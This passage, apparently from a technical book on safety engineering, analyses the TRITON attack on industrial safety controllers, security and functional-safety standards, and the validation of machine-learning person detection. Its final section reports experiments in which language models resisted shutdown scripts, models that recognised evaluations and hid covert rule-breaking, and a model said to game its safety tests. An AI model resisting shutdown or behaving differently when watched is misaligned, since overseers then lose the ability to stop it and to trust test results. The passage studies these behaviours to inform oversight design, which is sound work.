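E&E News describes a plant running normally, which suggests a false trip, although it also writes that the controllers acted to prevent a gas release and an explosion. Later investigations also point to a false trip. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which the controllers detected. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes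 the security firm FireEye, which found that a check of the program code between redundant processors had failed.

Schneider Electric told journalists that the system had done its job by shutting down, according to Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats* (2018). The self-checks did trigger the shutdown, but they caught a mistake by the intruders that better malware might have avoided. Andrew Kling, the company's director of cybersecurity, conceded in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not tripped. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later fixed the malware's known bugs and tested it. Its *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) reports that the repaired version could run any code on the controller.

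Nobody was hurt, and the plant was back in operation after ten days. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown and puts the lost revenue at $938,000. But E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, and it puts annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $250 million every ten days. The loss was probably much larger than $938,000, unless the part that stopped was very small.

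### Who was responsible

Investigators first had reason to suspect Iran, because a group linked to its government had also probed the plant's networks. In October 2018 FireEye, which Petro Rabigh had hired, connected the intrusion to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow. It had "high confidence" in this link, partly because someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read about TRITON, but said it had no specific evidence that the institute had developed the malware.

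The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020, according to E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz*. In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he and others allegedly designed the malware to make the safety systems act unsafely while appearing to work normally, and allegedly caused both shutdowns by mistake. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

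The intruders' ultimate aim is less clear. Disabling a safety system does not by itself endanger a process that is running normally. CISA considers it very likely that somebody had developed a second tool to disrupt the process at the same time, but nobody has found one. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, confirmed a second intrusion by the same group at a different facility.

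### What the certificate covered

The attacked controller, the Tricon, has three main processors that vote on every result, and it was certified for safety functions up to SIL 3. The US nuclear regulator had approved it for safety use in nuclear power stations in 2012, as the engineer Joe Weiss points out in Control Global's *Implications of the Triconex safety system hack* (2017). The evidence behind such a certificate concerns component faults and design errors. Voting protects against a defective chip in one processor, but Weiss writes that "triple redundancy does not equal cyber security". If an intruder loads the same altered program into all three processors, their results match and voting does not detect the change.

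Certification had not found every design error either. In December 2017 Schneider Electric told its customers that the evidence did not point to a vulnerability in its product, according to The Washington Times (2017). *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a government advisory from ICS-CERT, later listed two flaws that the company and government analysts had found in the older Tricon's system software during the investigation. In one, the software used data from certain parts of memory without checking it. Unless someone tampered with that data, the flaw could have remained harmless for the life of the plant. An assessor checking only whether the controller would stop the process in ordinary service might not have objected to it.

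The plant had also departed from the manufacturer's instructions. Kling said the safety system was connected to the company's wider network, although the instructions required it to be isolated. Staff had left the key on the front of the controllers in the "program" position, which allowed changes to the memory. Kling had an interest in stressing the customer's mistakes, but E&E News likewise reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in that position. As with Pilz's certificates, the approval was useful only if the user followed its conditions.

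### Why failure rates do not describe an opponent

The earlier calculation for the conveyor's two-channel stop gave a PFDavg of about 0.0005, assuming that one dangerous failure in twenty disables both channels. An intruder who changes the program in both channels always disables both. Suppose that on an average day there is a 1% chance that somebody has secretly altered the program to ignore the stop button. The probability that the stop fails in an emergency is then about 0.0105, which is only SIL 1. Better relays, or a third channel with the same program, could not reduce this probability below 0.01.

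There is also no way to measure the 1%, because the frequency of attacks, unlike the wear of relays, depends on who wants to harm a particular plant and what they have learned from earlier attempts. CISA warned that the TRITON files had become public and that others could build on them, so the absence of such attacks before 2017 is weak evidence of how often they would occur afterward.

In an attack, the timing of the failure is no longer random either. The conveyor's figure of one injury in 500 years holds only if the stop fails independently of the emergency. An intruder who controls both the process and its protection can disable the protection first and then cause the emergency. If such an attack succeeds once in 50 years, an accident happens once in 50 years, however rarely the hardware fails.

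A long service record has the same weakness. Thomas's 3,000 failure-free demands are evidence only about conditions that come up in normal use. Someone who knew about the Therac-25's data-entry error and wanted to cause harm could have triggered it every time. A human intruder, or an AI agent acting outside its limits, could exploit a known fault in the same way.

Thomas's method also requires software that stays the same, but the maker has to correct security flaws quickly. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the Tricon's software in June 2018. In 2022 the FBI reported that older versions were still in use and vulnerable, so some plants were running software with a long service record and a publicly known flaw.

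### The same intruder and a relay circuit

If the same people broke into the network of the factory with the conveyor, and the conveyor's stop circuit consisted of a button, two monitored relays and two contactors, they could take over the ordinary PLC and start the conveyor or change its speed. But pressing the button would interrupt the current to the relays, and no network message could restore it. On the heavy spindle of 1997, they could prevent the PLC from braking, so the spindle would take much longer to stop, but the timed relay would still cut the power after seven seconds.

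Attackers could do some damage to the relay circuit. If the machine uses the same contactors for normal starting and stopping, the PLC could switch them on and off until the contacts wore out or welded. This might eventually disable the stop in a circuit with one unmonitored contactor, which NFPA 79 allowed in 1997, but with two monitored contactors, the first weld would prevent the next start.

Anyone can defeat a relay circuit with a jumper wire, but they have to enter the factory, work cabinet by cabinet, and leave the wire where a colleague can find it. An intruder on a network can alter many controllers in one evening from another country. In 2003 engineers worried about technicians changing a safety program without permission, and a password was a reasonable protection against that. It provides much less protection against an intruder who has taken over the PC on which the technicians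 type it.

Weiss describes a large power plant that lost the control logic in every processor of its control system after "a network action", and he credits hardwired analogue safety systems with preventing catastrophic damage. He does not name the plant or say whether the action was hostile, so the example is hard to check. His case for hardwired protection is still sound for the worst hazards. A refinery has far too many measurements and sequences to go back to relays for everything, but it can give a few critical valves a hardwired trip alongside the programmable one. The German rules of the 1990s required such a combination for the most dangerous tasks, although they were written to guard against faults rather than intruders.

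### What the safety standards required

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" where this is reasonably foreseeable. If the analysis finds a threat, the developer should analyse it, identify the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. The software part requires the safety manual to describe any security measures the developer has taken. The hardware part doesn't mention security, and the scope clause excludes requirements for security policies and services.

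Peter Ladkin, a system safety researcher, reviews these clauses in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* and objects that IEC 61508 requires analyses and paperwork but no specific action to make a system secure. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, has stricter wording. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment, a design that can withstand the identified risks, and protection against unauthorised access to the program. Ladkin points out that it gives no guidance on who should have access.

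Ladkin checks both standards against weaknesses that the research institute Chatham House found at nuclear power stations in 2015, such as unchanged default passwords, undocumented internet connections and phones charging from control room computers. He thinks the required measures are not enough to eliminate any of them. This is a little harsh on IEC 61511, since an engineer who did the risk assessment properly should find an undocumented connection. Its guidance part also has a worked example with no outside connections. But guidance is not binding, and Ladkin is right that a company could complete the required documents and still have a controller that someone can reach from the internet.

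### Keys, security levels and logs

After the attack, the simplest advice was to keep the controller's key out of program mode. The FBI recommended procedures for changing the key's position, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. An inspector can easily check these measures by looking at the switch and reading the record. On the Tricon, a key in the right position would have kept the malware out. According to CISA, however, a controller that was already infected accepted the intruders' commands whatever the key's position. The key was therefore apparently an input to the software, like a stop button wired to an ordinary PLC, and did not physically disconnect the memory. A buyer of a new controller should ask whether its key physically disconnects the memory or is only an input to the software.

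Under IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, plant owners divide their networks into zones according to risk and control every connection between them. Manufacturers have to show how they looked for threats during design, how they tested the product against attack and how they deal with flaws reported later. The series' four security levels describe the kind of attacker rather than a failure rate.

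| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| **1** | Accidental or casual misuse |
| **2** | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| **3** | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems |
| **4** | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, the same specialist knowledge and strong motivation |

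Kling described the TRITON group as having "unlimited resources", which would put it at level 4. Assigning a level is more honest than inventing a probability of attack, but it depends on the assessors' judgement of what such people could do, and that judgement goes out of date. Schneider Electric states that the Tricon's successor, the Tricon CX, complies with IEC 62443. Later Triconex devices use digital signatures to show where a program came from, but CISA was cautious about this improvement. The signing certificates are on the engineering workstation, so an intruder who controls it could sign an altered program.

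The European Union has made security a legal requirement for machines. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. As adopted, it applies from January 2027. Builders must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions loaded after sale, available for five years after each upload.

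For the conveyor with a safety PLC, the builder will need to analyse who could reach the program and how, as well as provide the usual evidence about faults. A purely hardwired stop has no program to protect, so this part of the regulation adds very little work. The log should also help with honest mistakes, since about a fifth of HSE's 34 incidents came from changes after commissioning. It is weaker evidence against an intruder. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders deleted traces of their tools from the workstations once they realised investigators had noticed them. The builder should therefore keep the log where the machine's controllers and programming PC can add entries but not change existing ones.

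## Machine learning that decides when a machine must stop

A light curtain in front of a press stops the press when anything interrupts a beam, whether it is a worker's arm or a pallet of sheet metal that a forklift has pushed too far forward. A camera system with machine learning could stop the press only for people. It runs each image through a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels on many example pictures, so no programmer writes the rule for telling a person from a pallet.

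Suppose a builder points a camera at a marked area of floor in front of a large press. If a neural network recognises a person there while the tool is closing, a safety PLC stops the press. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, is available in an identical national edition as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It works through a similar case, in which a robot carries materials around a warehouse. A network estimates from camera images how far away everything in view is. Ordinary software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. Only the network and the distances it produces count as machine learning, and the builder can validate everything else under existing standards.

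### Which evidence still applies

Much of the evidence for the press is familiar, because the builder can treat the camera's electronics, the processor and the contactors like the hardware of any other stop circuit, and the safety PLC tests its outputs as usual. TR 5469 cites research that found deep neural networks (those with many layers) fairly insensitive to soft errors, which are brief disturbances that flip a bit in memory.

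The code that does the network's arithmetic is also conventional software, which people can review and test in the usual way. The difficulty is with the weights. An annex of TR 5469 goes through the software methods of IEC 61508 one by one, and the table summarises some of its results.

| Method | Code that runs the network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracing requirements to the design** | Applies | Hard, because the requirement itself may be vague |
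| **Coding rules** | Apply | Very difficult to apply |
| **Static analysis** | Applies | Harder, and reveals less |
| **Statement and branch coverage** | Applies | Possible, but reveals less |
| **Formal proof** | Possible for parts | Possible for parts at most |
| **Testing from the outside, including statistical tests** | Applies | Applies |
| **Repeating checks after a change** | Applies | Applies |

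The specification for the conveyor's emergency stop took two sentences. For the press it might read "stop when a person enters the area", but this doesn't define what a person looks like to a camera. TR 5469 gives the example of someone in a wheelchair. Near a press, a worker may also crouch to pick up an offcut or be half hidden behind the sheet they are carrying. In practice, the training pictures take the place of a detailed specification. If none of them shows someone crouching, a reviewer won't find that gap in any document.

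A reviewer can still examine the pictures. If the developers label each one by lighting, posture, clothing, position, load and background, with four possible values for each, there are 4,096 combinations, too many to photograph properly. But there are only 240 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can contain them all. TR 5469 describes checking pairs, or triples where the risk is higher. Checking pairs would reveal that nobody had photographed a crouching worker in dim light, but it could miss that no picture combined crouching, dim light and dark clothing.

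The warehouse robot avoids part of the problem because its network estimates distance, which a tester can check with a tape measure. The robot then stops for anything too close, whether a person or a pallet. A press builder could do the same and would have much better evidence, but would lose the main advantage over the light curtain.

Reading the logic doesn't help much either. An assessor can find the instruction in the conveyor program that refers to the stop button, but the network contains perhaps five million numbers, none of which refers to an arm or a jacket. Developers can produce heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision. These help them find mistakes, such as a network reacting to the yellow floor marking instead of the worker. However, TR 5469 warns that understanding some layers of a network does not justify calling its behaviour safe, because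 unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

Test coverage, which IEC 61508 highly recommends for conventional programs, is almost meaningless for a neural network. A typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph of an empty floor can execute every statement in the code. Coverage can therefore reach 100% before anyone has tested the network on an image of a person. Testing every possible input is impractical, since a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms.

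*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, also concludes that developers need alternative arguments to show that AI is safe, because they build it with methods very different from those that safety standards recommend. For the press, the most direct argument comes from testing the network on many scenes and counting how often it misses someone.

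### What 3,000 scenes can prove

The builder tests the network on 3,000 independent scenes in which a person enters the area, and the network recognises every person early enough for the press to stop. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests of a stop button, the builder can claim with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one person in 1,000 in scenes like those tested.

SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the builder has to convert the result:

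misses per hour = approaches per hour × probability of a miss

If people enter the area ten times an hour while the press is running, the test can only rule out miss rates above 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 per hour. That is one miss every 100 hours, or 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit. The table repeats the calculation for presses where people enter the area less often, assuming 2,000 operating hours a year.

| People enter the area | Misses per hour the test cannot rule out | Compared with the SIL 2 limit | Scenes without a miss needed for SIL 2 |
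|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten times an hour** | 0.01 | 10,000 times too high | 30 million |
| **Once in an eight-hour shift** | 0.000125 | 125 times too high | 375,000 |
| **Once in a 40-hour week** | 0.000025 | 25 times too high | 75,000 |
| **Once a year** | 0.0000005 | Half the limit | 1,500 |

These figures are upper limits, so the network may perform far better. Not every miss injures someone, because the worker may stop short of the tool. But that belongs in the risk assessment that sets the SIL, and the builder can't count it again in the network's favor. For the busy press, the gap is so large that the hardware hardly matters. Electronics with one dangerous failure in five million hours would raise the total from 0.01 to 0.0100002 per hour.

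The scenes also have to be independent, and it is easy to overcount them. Two and a half minutes of video at 20 images a second contain 3,000 images, but if they all show one worker in one jacket under one lamp, they provide little more evidence than a single scene. For the same reason, checking successive images helps less than one might hope. A dark jacket that blends into a dark floor in one image will probably do so in the next two, so a network that misses people in 10% of images is likely to miss someone in three successive images more often than the once in 1,000 times expected if misses were independent.

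A computer can generate 30 million different approaches to a press, far more than anyone could film. TR 5469 encourages simulation, particularly for scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a worker falling towards the tool. The developer must then show that the simulated images are realistic enough, for which there is no simple formula, and use physical tests to find what the simulator leaves out. If the simulator never produces a lens covered in oil mist, 30 million simulated scenes provide no evidence about how the system performs with a dirty camera.

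### Different light, different network

Suppose the factory adds a night shift and switches off half the lamps. One approach in twenty now happens in dim light, and none of the 3,000 test scenes was dim. The test no longer rules out that the network misses everyone at night, so the highest possible share of misses is:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

The limit has risen from one person in 1,000 to about one in 20, although nobody has changed the camera or the program. TR 5469 calls this data drift, meaning that the inputs in service come to differ from those used in training, and lists changed lighting as one cause. A relay contact also ages, but its monitoring contact reveals the fault at the next start, whereas the network gives an answer whether the picture is dim or bright.

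If the builder had expected the night shift and included dim scenes in proportion to how often they occur, the test would have contained about 150 of them. Passing all 150 would show only that the network misses fewer than 2% of people in dim light. TR 5469 suggests including more of the rare conditions that could do serious harm. With 1,000 dim scenes and 2,000 bright ones, passing every scene would show that the network misses fewer than about 0.3% of people in dim light and 0.15% in bright light. The builder would learn more about the night shift and slightly less about the day shift, which seems a good tradeoff.

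Suppose the network misses a worker in dark overalls who walks up to the press at night. The maker adds 500 pictures of people in dark overalls and retrains the network. In a conventional program, a correction might change one line, and a reviewer could trace which functions use it, but retraining can change every weight. According to TR 5469, data added to deal with one risk can also affect how well the network deals with others, so the new version may recognise dark overalls but miss someone in a white coat whom the old one recognised. The 3,000 successes were recorded with the old version, so they don't show how reliable the new one is.

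The maker can run the stored scenes through the new network in an afternoon, much faster than waiting for 3,000 new emergencies. But this test is valid only if the scenes played no part in choosing the network. Suppose the maker trains 20 versions, each of which really misses one person in 1,000, and releases one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 64%. To keep the claim of 95% confidence, the maker has to test the chosen version once on scenes that nobody used to train or select it. Collecting new scenes for each test makes frequent updates expensive, even if every update improves the network.

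### What the standards say in 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has one entry on AI in its tables of software methods. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1.

The entry's full title in TR 5469 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", though the blog post reads it as guidance on AI in general. It appears in the table on software architecture, among methods for detecting and recovering from faults. Read literally, it covers AI that corrects faults in a system and does not mention a network that recognises people. This narrower reading fits the title better, but an assessor looking for guidance on the press camera will find no closer entry, and one who is wary of AI at SIL 2 can reasonably cite it. TR 5469 notes that the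 entry is under review for future editions.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which may include a simple formula whose few settings an engineer can check. For Class II, they cover part of the task, and the developer can identify further methods for the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. The report also grades how directly the AI affects the safety function.

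| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the press |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The network decides whether to stop the press |
| **A2** | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of wear in the contactors |
| **B1, B2** | Used only to develop the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the function developed | A tool helps write the stop program |
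| **C** | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the press when someone approaches, so the light curtain has to act less often |
| **D** | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network plans the day's production |

The report puts the network in the warehouse robot at level A1 and in Class II because methods exist for each property that matters, such as robustness or verifiability. This test is generous, since a method can exist without being good enough for the risk. For deciding when verification is complete, the example lists test plans and stopping criteria fixed in advance, but not how many images are enough. A builder can use the report to organise the work, but not to show that 3,000 scenes, or 30 million, would satisfy SIL 2.

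Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024. The second part contains guidance. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. The third part gives example applications. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, so the series was still incomplete that spring.

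ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles. In a white paper on detecting people in industrial settings, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, uses that document's life cycle for machine learning. The borrowing makes sense because both systems have to recognise people. A press can stop more easily than a car, though, because an unnecessary stop usually does it no harm. Its builder can therefore set the network to report a person even on weak evidence, which reduces misses but causes more false stops. How far the builder can go depends on how many false stops workers will tolerate before they bypass the camera.

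Standards for sensors are also changing. An older specification, IEC TS 62998-1, lets a developer break "detect a person" down into measurable steps, such as requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a given tolerance. According to TR 5469, this works whatever software produces the value, including AI. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft European standard on the same subject that links a sensor's performance to the established safety levels. Railway engineers are more cautious. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to their software standard would acknowledge machine learning's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

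### Putting a simple monitor around the network

When there is only weak evidence that a complicated component is safe, engineers usually put a simple component around it. TR 5469 calls this a safety cage. For example, if a network chooses the speed of the press to save energy, a conventional limiter with a few lines of code can cap that speed at a safe value. The builder then has to prove only that the limiter works.

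Checking the output with a monitor works well for learned control but poorly for learned recognition. A monitor can detect that a speed of three metres per second exceeds a limit of one. But nothing in the answer "nobody is there" shows whether it is right, so a monitor can check it only by detecting people in some other way.

At the press, that other way could be a light curtain close to the tool. The camera slows the press when someone approaches, and the curtain stops it if the person keeps walking. If the curtain and its stop circuit meet SIL 2, the press meets its target even if the network never detects anyone. The network's usage level then changes from A1 to C, and 3,000 scenes are ample evidence for a device that mainly saves production time. Where a builder has room for the curtain, this is clearly the best design.

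Using a simple safety device to limit a neural network does not always work. If the builder bought the camera to replace the light curtain, for instance so that forklifts could deliver pallets while the press was running, no simple device is left to distinguish a pallet from a person. Strict limits can also make the network pointless because, as TR 5469 warns, a component under very tight limits may end up behaving just like the limiter.

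A monitor can also miss a worker. If he steps through the curtain and stands between it and the tool, the beams are clear again, and a colleague who cannot see him can reset the stop and start the press. The camera could detect him, but his safety would then depend on the network after all.

A monitor that was once adequate can become inadequate when the machine changes. Suppose a press stops within 0.3 seconds and people walk at 1.6 metres per second. They cover 0.48 metres while it stops, so a light curtain 0.6 metres from the tool is far enough away. If the factory speeds up the press so that it takes 0.5 seconds to stop, they cover 0.8 metres. The curtain still detects everyone and passes its tests, but a worker may reach the tool before it stops.

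Some developers use a second network as the monitor. It can catch individual errors, but both networks may fail on the same inputs, as happened among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. Researchers can make a network give a wrong answer by changing a picture slightly, sometimes just by putting stickers on an object, and TR 5469 reports that such pictures generally cause errors in networks of other designs too. A network's confidence score is not a reliable check either, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

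For the night shift, a plain light meter would help more. If the hall is darker than it was in any of the tests, a few lines of conventional code stop the press. This turns a possible dangerous failure into a safe one, and an assessor can check the code in an hour. The meter would not detect glare on one part of the lens or an unfamiliar kind of clothing. According to TR 5469, simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data.

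### Products and what their certificates cover

In April 2025 a Czech company announced a camera sensor that recognises people near machines and stops the machine within milliseconds. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) claims a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and describes the device as the first camera sensor of its kind to have one. The entry on AI in IEC 61508 advises against using it above SIL 1. Fraunhofer IKS writes that technical and legal challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. The certificate suggests that this statement is too broad for SIL 1, the lowest level, but is not evidence against it for SIL 2 and above.

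A buyer should still ask what the certificate covers. The hardware and conventional code can meet SIL 1 even if the network's miss rate was tested separately or not at all. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. With ten approaches an hour, the network could miss no more than one person in a million. Showing that directly would take three million scenes without a miss. If the assessor accepted fewer, the buyer needs to know why, and for what lighting, clothing and distances.

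The meaning of "safe" can vary widely between products. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises a vehicle camera that distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns the driver. It says the camera communicates with the vehicle in a functionally safe environment, which is a narrower claim than saying that the camera reliably recognises people. The driver must also act on the warning, much as an operator must activate a manual stop.

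The German sensor maker Sick sells a camera that uses AI to recognise people outdoors and prevent false alarms, which Vollmuth describes in *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*. It also sells the safeVisionary2, which measures distance from the time light takes to return and is certified to performance level c, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. The failure rates allowed at level c fall within the range for SIL 1. A camera that measures distance can protect a three-dimensional zone without identifying what has entered it, so its maker can define and test for a missed detection much more easily than for a camera that has to recognise people.

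### An outside assessor from January 2027

The EU's new machinery regulation, which also contains the security rules for control systems, applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must always assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". As of 1 July 2026, the consolidated text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), listed only one amendment, from October 2024.

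A maker of self-evolving safety components has to have them assessed by an outside body, even at the lowest level. This is stricter than IEC 61508, which allows the assessor to come from the maker's own company. The requirement applies regardless of how likely a failure is, which is sensible as long as nobody can measure that likelihood well.

It is less clear which components count as self-evolving. The press camera's weights stay fixed after training, and its behaviour changes only if the maker installs a new version, so in everyday language its network does not evolve by itself. Intertek (2025), a testing company, nevertheless thinks that most components based on machine learning will probably fall under the rule. It argues that training is itself a form of evolution and that the resulting complexity is the same whether or not learning continues. This interpretation is not official, and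 Intertek would gain business from it.

TR 5469 offers a better argument for reading the regulation to include components that stop learning before they enter service. Its classification allows AI inside a safety function to learn only during development, so a regulation limited to components that keep learning in service would apply almost exclusively to products that a careful maker would not sell. But lawmakers may have wanted to catch those products, so the argument is not conclusive. Until the authorities clarify the wording, the builder of the press would be wise to plan for an outside assessment. The assessor can check the hardware calculation and the conventional code by established rules, but will have to decide how many scenes are enough for the network unless the requirements part of TS 22440 appears in time and sets a number.

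## Advanced AI systems as the thing to be stopped

A press may fail to stop because its contactors weld or its program contains errors, but it does not try to prevent anyone from stopping it. Even the tampering at Petro Rabigh was done by people. Machinery standards therefore only had to address whether the stop works.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, open files and use online services while it works on a task for hours or days. People can stop it by revoking its access to those tools, ending the processes that run it, or cutting the power to the computers. Lawmakers or regulators who require such a stop may need evidence that it works when somebody uses it, and that the agent does not interfere with it or hide whatever would have led somebody to use it.

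An engineer can test the stop path by triggering it and checking that everything has stopped. Evidence about the system's conduct has to come from watching it, and it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

The more separate the stop path is from the AI system, the less evidence is needed about how the system will behave. If a person opens a contactor by hand, no command from the system can close it again. A stop script on the same computer works only as long as the system does not interfere with it.

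### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an emergency stop. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal class that includes systems that identify people remotely by their faces. Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that the system then "come to a halt in a safe state".

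For the conveyor, the safe state is a motor without power. Article 14 doesn't define the safe state for an AI system that has, for example, sent half of a batch of payments. It also sets no test, failure rate or time limit, and names no assessor. Some of this detail may come from standards and conformity assessment, as it did for machines, since other parts of the Act cover both. But Article 14 itself gives developers a lot of discretion. It requires the stop to be "appropriate and proportionate", and lets a provider either build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or leave them to the organisation that uses it.

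The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

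Article 14 also covers high-risk systems in use, while the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A developer training a new model privately would struggle to find its obligations in paragraph 4(e), although the most serious known failure to stop AI agents in time began during training.

TensorFeed reports that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in effect since 1 January 2026. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it prescribes no stop button, failure rate or outside assessor. It does touch on how models behave. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, sometimes extends risk assessment to models used only inside the company, where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI itself decides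 what evidence is enough.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements based on capability. The company later proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

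### Experiments in which models could avoid shutdown

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models let themselves be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical reply, summarises the design. A model worked through a series of questions and learned partway that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later questions.

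Schlatter and colleagues reported resistance in up to 97% of runs under some conditions, but the rates varied widely between models. According to the reply, most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Both readings fit the data, which show that resistance can occur in released models but not that it is typical.

An average over all the models would not help a user who runs only one model. Testing that model 100 times without seeing resistance would also prove little about rare cases, because by the arithmetic for failure-free tests, 100 such runs rule out only resistance rates above about 3%.

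The reply separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest, which the experiments support, is that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. A stronger one is that some future models probably will too unless developers intervene. The strongest is that they will probably do so when the consequences would be catastrophic. The reply raises the question of whether evidence for the weakest claim is enough for the strongest, and it is hard to see how it could be. A model's resistance to shutdown during a quiz does not show whether it would resist or comply if much more were at stake.

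The reply also questions whether resisting a stop is always undesirable. Machine builders face a similar problem because an emergency stop must not switch off the magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece. But the machine's designer decides in advance what has to stay on. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a written list of tasks it may finish before halting, so that the agent doesn't decide this itself at the moment of the stop.

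The shutdown script in these experiments resembles a stop button wired to an ordinary PLC, because it was software in the model's own working environment. The results are a good reason not to build a stop that way, but they have little bearing on a contactor that the model cannot reach.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a relay, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training a model called o3 not to break rules covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside testing.

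The problem persists in newer models. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Apollo, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR all found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reasons about its evaluations and conceals its behaviour in them. This is a secondhand account with a strong headline, and METR's own description is more restrained. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks that the version called GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

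Tests may provide less evidence about a model's behaviour in real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests of whether a model leaves its stop path alone, and it passes them all. If the model behaves the same in tests and in real use, this rules out failure rates above one in 1,000. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide information about real use, and they rule out only failure rates above one in 100. If it recognises every test, the passes provide no information about real use. The developer can't just discard the recognised tests, because a model doesn't always mention in its reasoning that it has recognised one.

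The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but a threshold based on what models write will miss those that recognise a test without mentioning it.

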